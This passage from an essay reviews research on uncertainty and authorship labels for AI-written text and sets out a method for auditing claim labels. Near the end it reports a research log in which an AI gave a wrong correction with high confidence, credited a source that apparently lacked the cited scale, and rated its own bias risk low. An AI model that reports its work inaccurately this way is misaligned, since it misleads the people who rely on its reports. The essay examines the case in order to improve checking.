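Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded clicks and searches. They gave 192 Americans eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one score for the whole answer, highlights on uncertain words, or a diagram that split the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own score. The diagram is the most similar to a set of claim labels.

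| Measure | No uncertainty shown | Diagram with a score for each argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 56% | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | 25% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 67% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 65% |

The diagram considerably reduced checking, even though it also lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. It did not make them more likely to agree with the AI. Highlights on single words, by contrast, raised agreement to 73% and did not significantly change how often people checked.

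The checks people still made may have been better targeted, however. People who saw the diagram clicked and searched significantly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people who saw no uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The fourth premise requires this kind of selective checking, but accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because the better targeting only made up for the missing checks. The diagram also changed the answer's layout, so the scores may not be what discouraged people from checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere, and one participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

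In all three experiments, by Warren, Poelitz and Martin-Boyle, labels changed what people believed. The change was small when the label was only "high" or "low" and much larger when it described what the AI had done. The labels' effect on what people did depended on how much work the response took. Rejecting a puzzle move took one click, and people did it far more often when a hedge included an instruction to do so. People asked the AI to explain or verify its move, the option closest to checking, for 7% of moves with the original messages and 12% with well-targeted hedges. Improving a draft takes longer still, and the experiment that tested this found no change.

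Readers seem to treat a label mainly as a judgement of the claim's reliability, and only occasionally as a reason to investigate it. This makes the labeller's mistakes more harmful. When a sound claim is tagged "[unverified]", checking the source would take readers a few minutes and convince them of the claim, but if they discount it and read on, nothing corrects the error.

It also strengthens the case for labels that give a reason. The piece descriptions worked because people could judge the move without asking for anything or opening another page.

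## What labels do to the claims around them

In the passage about the database index, only the claim that the index needs no extra memory is untagged. The fifth premise is that untagged claims like this one don't gain undeserved credit. The objection that labels falsely reassure readers is strongest here, because an accurate label on one claim can still mislead readers about the next.

### Two labellers and 100 claims

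When a report labels its doubtful claims, the unlabelled ones do deserve somewhat more trust. Suppose 20 of a report's 100 claims are false, and a labeller flags 20 claims as doubtful, 12 of which are false. A flagged claim then has a 60% chance of being false. Of the 80 unflagged claims, eight are false, or 10%. A reader who knew that a fifth of the claims were false should now give each unflagged claim a 90% chance of being true, up from 80%.

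She may take a missing flag to mean that someone checked the claim, much as some chatbot users take "confident" to mean "double-checked". If so, her trust in those 80 claims rises from 80%, which was ten points too low, to 100%, which is ten points too high. Trusting them too little leads to some unnecessary checking, but after the change she relies on eight false claims and sees no reason to look at them again.

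A second labeller also flags 20 claims, but only four of them are false.

| | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among the 20 flagged | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| False claims among the 80 unflagged | 8 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second labeller's flags are no better than random, but both reports have 20 flags and look equally careful. A reader who treats the second report's unflagged claims as checked accepts 16 false ones.

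Even the first labeller's eight misses are probably not a random sample of errors. An AI that copies a number from the wrong run usually has no more sign of an error than if it had copied the right one, so the mistake that makes the claim false also leaves it unflagged. A model can also fail to mark claims it should have marked, which makes unmarked claims less reliable than they look. Pham and Tran's system often did this, and its unmarked answers were right less often than those it marked as confident.

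### The implied truth effect

The best-known evidence on unmarked items comes from research on fake news. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began tagging some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how such tags affect the false stories that fact-checkers haven't checked.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tagged headlines averaged 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group without tags. But the group with tags gave the untagged false headlines an average of 0.229, and it rated true headlines at 0.542, compared with 0.530 in the group without tags. The overall gain for untagged headlines was about a third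 of the loss for tagged ones. Both effects were very small, perhaps because many people overlooked or misunderstood the tag.

The second study used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to miss. In it, 1,568 people who share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

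| Headline | No stamps used | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from the increase produced by a "TRUE" stamp.

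Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. But marking some items as true also counts against the unmarked ones. People became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp (35.2%, down from 40.9%).

Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that even a perfectly rational reader would trust unmarked headlines more. In a simple version, fact-checkers check a share *c* of the headlines, stamp the false ones and never make a mistake. A true headline always escapes a stamp, while a false one escapes with probability 1 − *c*. If a headline had a probability *p* of being true beforehand, then without a stamp its probability becomes:

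> *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

This probability is higher than *p* whenever the fact-checkers check anything and the reader had any doubt. In the second study, half the headlines were true, and participants were told that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. The formula gives 80%, and 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. If fact-checkers also stamp the true headlines they check, true and false headlines go unstamped equally often, so a missing stamp leaves the probability at *p*.

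Readers misjudge unflagged claims mainly because they overestimate how much the labeller examined. For example, 80% of the claims in a report might be true. If the labeller examined a random 10% of all the claims and flagged every false one it found, an unflagged claim has an 82% chance of being true. A reader who thinks the labeller examined 75% would put that chance at 94%.

The experiment suggests that explaining the labels doesn't fully prevent this. The group that saw only "FALSE" stamps was told that unstamped headlines were either true or unchecked, yet 38.3% of the group said afterwards that unstamped headlines had passed a check. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, the figure was 16.0%. The inference had some basis, since fact-checkers had in effect cleared 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines. It would be much less reliable in a report whose writer flagged a few doubts and checked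 nothing else.

### How strong the evidence is

Warnings reduce belief in the false items that carry them and increase belief in the false items that don't, so the net effect depends on the share that is marked. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings make false news more credible on average if they cover less than a third of it. Based on the first study's figures, the break-even point is nearer a quarter. The first labeller in the example above flags 60% of the false claims, which is above both thresholds, while the second flags 20%, which is below both. These thresholds come from headlines, so they are only a rough guide for reports.

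Most tests of warnings avoid this problem. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which a high proportion of the false posts carried warnings. That left few unmarked false posts that could seem more credible for lacking a warning.

Other researchers have looked for the implied truth effect and not found it. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that neither a "Disputed" nor a "Rated false" tag affected belief in untagged headlines. A general warning about misleading stories made true headlines seem less accurate, which is the opposite direction from the implied truth effect.

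*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested two labels on 16 headlines. A "false" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.56 points on a six-point scale, and an "AI-generated" label lowered them by 0.17. Neither label had a significant effect on unlabelled headlines. With about 400 people in each condition, the study would probably have detected a spillover a third as large as the "false" label's own effect, but not one a third as large as the "AI-generated" label's. It also put the "false" label on every false headline, so it couldn't test whether people find a false headline more credible when it is left unlabelled among labelled ones.

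The effect is probably real when the labels are conspicuous and readers believe most items were checked, and small or absent otherwise. A research document with a label on every second sentence may well meet both conditions.

### From headlines to research prose

Headlines come from many outlets, so readers learn little about one headline's writer from a warning on another. The claims in a report usually share a writer and a labeller, so each flag is also evidence of how careful they are. Students in Jensen's study trusted scientists more when the scientists admitted the limitations of their research. A similar gain in trust could make the implied truth effect stronger in a report, and a writer could exploit this by flagging a few harmless guesses and leaving the main result unflagged.

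But flagging some of a source's claims can also make readers doubt the rest. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges on half of an AI's answers seemed to make people more careful with the unhedged answers too. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, and it was found with AI text rather than headlines. However, those hedges were blunt phrases such as "I'm not sure", and many readers would take "[inferred]" to describe how a claim was reached more than how doubtful it is.

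Readers also know less about research claims than about political news. In the first headline study, people gave true headlines an average rating of 0.536 and false ones 0.214, so their own judgement mattered far more than the tags. Someone with no experience of databases has little basis for judging whether an index needs extra memory, so the labels could influence their answer more.

A reader may also draw a more specific conclusion from a missing label. She may assume that a headline without a "FALSE" stamp is true or, in a document that uses "[inferred]" tags, that a claim without one was measured. In the database passage, she could wrongly conclude that someone ran a memory test.

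Claims in a report also depend on each other, as headlines rarely do. Suppose the passage ended with the untagged sentence "The index will therefore help most on machines with slow disks." This conclusion rests on the tagged inference about disk reads, so it is no more certain than that inference. A reader who follows the labels would discount the inference but accept the conclusion, and would then be too confident in the conclusion.

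These differences point in both directions, and nobody seems to have measured their combined effect in a research document.

### Notices about who wrote a text

Authorship labels offer a different kind of evidence. They don't indicate whether any particular claim is true, so their effects show how much a notice can change readers' trust in a text when its content stays the same.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It didn't affect people's general concern about misinformation online, so the distrust doesn't seem to have spread far beyond the article, although participants didn't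 rate a second, unlabelled article.

Part of this penalty comes from what readers assume the label means. In a second experiment by Altay and Gilardi, an "AI-generated" label with no definition lowered ratings about as much as one defined to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had little effect when it was defined to mean that AI had only polished a journalist's text or drafted the article from a journalist's sources. Without a definition, people apparently assumed the most extreme of these meanings.

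A study of research abstracts seems to show the opposite. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people, most with experience of machine-learning research, to rate abstracts written by a person, edited by AI or written by AI. Some knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
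|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in AI-written abstracts, but the increase was only 0.03 points, from 0.51 to 0.54. Their conclusion seems to rest on 0.54 being significantly different from zero when 0.51 was not, which is no evidence that the two differ from each other. The gains for the other two kinds of abstract are much larger, though the paper doesn't report a direct test of them either. The safest reading is that disclosure may have raised trust in abstracts with a human author and did almost nothing for AI-written ones.

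The two studies can both be right, because the readers who saw no notice were doing different tasks. Akpinar's guessing group had to look for signs of AI in every abstract, so telling readers the answer removed a doubt that the task had raised. Wang's participants didn't have to guess who wrote the article, so the notice probably raised more doubts than it settled. A random half had first read that news media were starting to use generative AI, and in this half the notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less than in the other half. People who already have AI text in mind may therefore react to a claim label differently from people who have never thought about it.

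Reassuring labels can do more harm than discouraging ones. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. All five groups of participants rated the same comments, and each participant saw either one authorship label on every comment or no label.

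| Label | Logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

People rated sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label. They rated fallacious comments about 1.4 points lower with no label, but only about half a point lower with a "human" label. People who saw either of the two reassuring labels finished about three minutes sooner and were just as confident in their ratings.

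"Measured" and "verified" are reassuring labels too. If they work the same way, a reader who sees "[measured]" beside two timings may be less critical of the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion, which the label doesn't cover. This is an extrapolation, since Nahar and colleagues tested labels on whole sets of comments, not single claims. But the effect was large: a notice that carried no information about the logic made a difference of nearly a full point on a five-point scale.

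### Why silence also misleads

Defenders of labels can reply that unlabeled prose also gives false reassurance, because every sentence seems equally sound when guesses and findings read alike. Removing the tags from the database passage would not show readers that the explanation is a guess.

Readers in Akpinar's guessing group had to fill such a gap by guessing who had written each abstract. Of 33 AI-written abstracts, they took 20 for human work and recognised three. One reader credited an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher", while another blamed AI for complicated phrases that a person had written. Readers who knew who had written the abstracts commented more on substance, such as missing numbers. Similarly, people in an experiment by Park and colleagues reported fewer errors when an AI's reasoning sounded confident.

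Nahar's results are less favourable to this reply. The group with no labels gave fallacies the lowest ratings, so the lack of labels did not harm that group. Nahar and colleagues still argue against removing labels, because participants ranked having no disclosure as their least preferred option. But preferences are a poor guide, as the same participants ranked the two most misleading labels highest. Readers can also spot a fallacy from the text alone, whereas checking that 310 ms came from the right run takes more than reading a fluent sentence.

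The reply is right that the alternative to labels is unlabelled prose, not perfect knowledge. Whether labels are an improvement depends on what the reader would have done without them. Imagine two readers of the 100-claim report. One believes every claim that has no flag. The other would have checked the 20 claims that her decision depends on and found all the errors among them, but now checks the 20 flagged claims instead. If the flags have nothing to do with which claims matter to her, the averages are:

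| | No labels | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the trusting reader accepts | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| False claims left among the careful reader's 20 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The trusting reader accepts fewer false claims with either labeller, although with the second she also gives up 16 true claims to avoid four false ones. The careful reader does worse even with the good labeller, because she relies on its list instead of her own. False reassurance therefore most harms people who would otherwise have been careful. Such readers may be a minority, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment left most of the sources unopened.

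Careful readers can avoid this loss by keeping their own list of claims to check and using the labels only to decide what to check first. Writers can help by labelling every claim that a decision might depend on, including those they have checked, so that readers never have to interpret a missing label. Labelling every claim "unverified" would also remove the ambiguity, but it wouldn't help readers decide which claims to check. In the database passage, a two-word label fixes the problem: "[not measured] The index needs no extra memory."

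## How a document's labels can be tested

Good labels and careless ones look the same on the page, so the only way to tell them apart is to check some of the claims. A proper audit has to sample claims with reassuring labels and claims with no label, not just those that look doubtful, because errors in the first two groups give readers false reassurance.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a team wants to audit an AI-drafted report with 400 claims. The AI labeled 200 "measured", 60 "inferred" and 40 "unverified", and left 100 unlabeled.

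1. The team defines each label by a condition that can fail. "Measured" could mean that a log contains this value for the run and conditions that the sentence describes. A figure from the wrong run would fail this test. "Supported by evidence" is too loose, because almost any claim could pass. "Unverified" needs a condition too, for example that the labeller searched the logs and found no support.

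2. Someone splits the text into claims and draws a random sample from each label and from the unlabelled text, here 30 from each group. If auditors choose the claims themselves, they will probably favour ones that look wrong or are easy to check.

3. The team removes the labels, shuffles the 120 claims and gives them to someone who neither wrote nor labelled them. This matters because labels sway judgement, as even the random ones did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Removing the labels isn't a perfect disguise, since a "may" in the sentence can give the label away.

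4. The checker uses the logs and cited sources to decide whether each claim is true as written. "Cannot tell" is a separate answer, and the team decides beforehand how to count it. Simply dropping these claims would flatter any label whose claims are hard to check.

5. The team restores the labels and compares the error rates. It also tests each label against its own condition, because a claim can be true and still have the wrong label.

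The results might look like this:

| Label | Claims in the report | Claims checked | False | Estimated false claims in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 200 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred | 60 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Unverified | 40 | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| No label | 100 | 30 | 6 | 20 |

The checker found that 20 of the 120 sampled claims were false, or 17%, but this overstates the report's error rate. The sample has as many "unverified" claims as "measured" ones, while the report has five times as many "measured" ones. Adjusting for each group's size in the report gives about 42 false claims in 400, or roughly 10%. Almost half of them are in the unlabelled text, where a reader has no warning.

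### How much 30 checks can show

None of the 30 sampled "measured" claims in the first row was false, but the 95% upper bound on the error rate for all such claims is still 9.5%. If 9.5% of them were false, a random sample of 30 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. A single error among the 30 would raise the upper bound to about 15%.

When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. It falls below 5% after 59 error-free checks and below 1% after 299.

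These figures describe how the labeller performs over a very large number of claims. The bound is lower for a single document because the sample covers a good part of its claims. The bound is 17 false claims (8.5%) for a report with 200 "measured" claims, and two (5%) for a report with 40. Clustered errors weaken this result. If 20 of the sampled claims come from the same log, checking them is closer to one check of that log than to 20 independent checks.

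Small samples also make it hard to compare labels. The unlabelled text had six errors and the "measured" claims had none. That difference is probably real, because if both groups were equally reliable, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. A gap of three errors to none would arise by chance about one time in four.

### Labelling everything "unverified"

A labeller can avoid being proved wrong by tagging every claim "unverified". The tag warns readers about claims that turn out to be false, and it is still correct for claims that turn out to be true, because nobody had checked them. But since every claim has the same tag, readers can't use it to decide which claims to check first.

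AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the labels separate true claims from false ones. A document with 80 true claims and 20 false ones has 1,600 pairs of one true and one false claim. If every claim is labelled "unverified", every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

The measure also gives a low score to labellers who give almost every claim the same label. Suppose one tags five true claims "verified" and the other 95 claims "unverified". The score is only 0.53 because just 100 pairs have different labels, even though every "verified" tag is right and every false claim carries a warning. The labels in the audited report score about 0.81 when "measured" is ranked first, then "inferred", no label and "unverified", and each group is scaled to its real size. This assumes that the "measured" claims contain no errors.

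A score of 0.5 doesn't prove bad faith. Labelling everything "unverified" is honest if nobody has checked anything, though one sentence at the top of the document would tell readers the same thing. The label is easier to test if "unverified" means that the labeller searched the logs and found nothing, because any value with that label that is plainly in the logs is then a labelling error.

### Whether checkers agree

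An audit's results can also vary because checkers apply the same definition differently. The best evidence on this comes from intelligence analysis, because ICD 203 requires American agencies to evaluate their reports against its standards. The standards include describing sources properly, explaining uncertainty and separating information from assumptions.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), tested how consistently people can apply these standards. They ran two experiments, one without training and one with basic training, in which people rated reports on invented problems. They then compared these ratings with those of experts who had helped develop the problems. Training made the raters agree more with each other and with the experts. The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the marks for separate standards into one score.

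In a follow-up published in 2019, 15 people rated the reasoning in 64 reports. All had completed or were taking a research degree, and all had marked essays before. They first spent two hours practising on sample reports and discussing their disagreements, until they seemed to interpret the standards the same way. The table shows their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports rather than the raters.

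| Raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation | Conventional description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

One trained person's score is therefore a weak basis for judging a report. An average of three is much better, although its margin of error is wide (0.42 to 0.80). Averaging works because one rater's harshness tends to cancel out another's leniency. The official procedure also involves three people, but two of them agree on a rating and the third reviews it.

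Vague criteria caused much of the disagreement. The raters disagreed most about whether a report used visual information effectively. Without that criterion, three raters reached 0.76, about the same as six raters using all the criteria (0.77). So it is worth looking for badly defined labels before hiring more checkers.

Averaging the raters' scores can't remove a mistake they all share. Several raters felt that the scoring guide encouraged box-ticking, and one complained that it rewarded reports for blatantly separating kinds of information under headings, even when they did it badly. A document full of claim labels could earn high marks for the same reason. The audit should therefore compare claims with evidence instead of rating how transparent the document seems.

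Checkers probably agree more often about single claims than about the quality of a whole report. The two people who traced numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues agreed on 94% of the claims they both labelled. For yes-or-no questions, a majority vote can replace the average. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

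### A research log and the word "Remote"

A public research log shows what checking a single label can involve. Moore, an engineer with about forty years' experience, publishes articles on the website *The Infrastructure Mindset* with the evidence AI tools gathered for them, and invites readers to check it. The site's archive includes *Research Standards for AI-Assisted Writing*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 assessed twelve claims on 13 March 2026.

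Part of the first claim was that ICD 203's likelihood scale runs from "Remote" (1–5%) to "Almost certain" (95–99%). In the assessment published by The Infrastructure Mindset (2026), the AI concluded with high confidence that "Remote" is not an ICD 203 term and that the claim should say "Almost no chance". But ODNI's directive lists both terms for that band. The claim's only flaw was the smaller one of mixing the directive's two sets of terms, taking "Remote" from one and "Almost certain" from the other.

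The log is detailed enough to reconstruct much of what happened. The AI tried to read the directive as a PDF at two addresses and failed both times. It then opened an ODNI web page about objectivity, which became its primary source. The Infrastructure Mindset's record of that search lists the result as the "full text of nine standards", with no mention of a scale. A copy of the page from September 2025 has no scale either.

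Yet the evidence note *Seven-Point Probability Scale Confirmed* credits the scale to this page. The note gives one set of terms and no web address. The note behind the rejection of "Remote" names no source. The AI may have found a summary with only one set of terms or relied on its training, but the log doesn't show which.

The stated reason for high confidence was that the AI had directly accessed the primary government source. It had opened a government page, but apparently not one that contained the scale. In the self-audit recorded in The Infrastructure Mindset, the AI rated the risk of bias as low in all four areas (how it chose, searched for, evaluated and combined sources) and raised no flags. None of these areas required it to reopen the page and look for the scale.

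The AI also rated the claim "Likely (55–80%)" because it was largely correct but needed two corrections before anyone could use it word for word. The AI was rating how much of the claim was right, not how likely the claim was to be true, so no check could show whether 55–80% was accurate.

On 31 March, Moore's system assessed 14 related claims in three runs. One run produced *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale*, which lists "Almost no chance/Remote" for the lowest band, based on a copy of the scale on the code-sharing site GitHub. This run didn't read the directive's PDF either, and it also reported high confidence, so the same label accompanied a wrong answer and a right one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 31 March claim already mentioned that the scale has two sets of terms, which gave the AI a reason to look for both.

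This case can't show how reliable the log's "High" labels are in general. Ten of the twelve assessments on 13 March had that label, and this one is of interest because it contains a known error. An audit would draw assessments at random. Moore's article *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?* prints both sets of terms correctly, so the error doesn't seem to have reached its readers.

The 13 March run, part of an experiment on prompts, illustrates the difference between following a procedure and getting the right answer. The AI always did the self-audits and search logs when given strict instructions, and never did them otherwise. The stricter prompt also led it to lower its rating for four of the twelve claims. These changes appear in the log under "calibration", but lower ratings are better calibrated only if the claims really are less certain. The AI lowered its rating for the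 ICD 203 claim partly because of a correction that was itself wrong.

*The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It.* describes a step that Moore added to the method after "real failures", in which the AI rereads every cited source and compares it with the assessment. This step would probably have caught this error, since the scale doesn't seem to be on the cited page. The method also allows reruns without access to earlier results. If two runs give different answers, as these did about "Remote", someone should open the original document. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs can rely on the same faulty summary.

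### Whether an audit is worth the cost

Checking whether the directive contains "Remote" takes a minute with the document open, but most claims take longer. The specialists who worked on DeepFact needed about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, the 120-claim audit would take each checker 50 hours, or 150 hours in total for three checkers. A reader whose decision depends on 15 claims could check them all in a little over six hours.

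For someone reading a single report, checking those 15 claims is better because it shows which of them are wrong, whereas an audit only estimates how often each kind of claim is wrong. Even a good audit result leaves a lot of doubt about a particular decision. If the error rate for "measured" claims were at the upper bound of 9.5%, and errors were independent, a decision that relied on five such claims would have a 39% chance of relying on at least one false one.

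AI checkers are cheaper but make errors. DeepFact's verifier would cost about $140 to check 120 claims, but it was wrong about 17% of the time. If it were wrong equally often about true claims, it would reject about five of 30 true claims labeled "measured". A person would have to review each rejection, and the false claims it accepted would go unnoticed.

An audit makes more sense when the same labeller produces many documents. A team that publishes a report every week could spread the 50 hours over a year, and would learn which labels its readers can rely on. The result applies only to that labeller, so if the team changed the model or rewrote the prompt, it would need to check at least a small new sample.

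A team can save work by recording the label whenever someone checks an important claim, preferably after a colleague has hidden the label from the checker. Ten "measured" claims from each of six reports make 60 checks. If all 60 claims hold, the upper bound on the error rate is just below 5%. The claims wouldn't be a random sample, so this figure would apply only to the kind of claim the team considers important enough to check.
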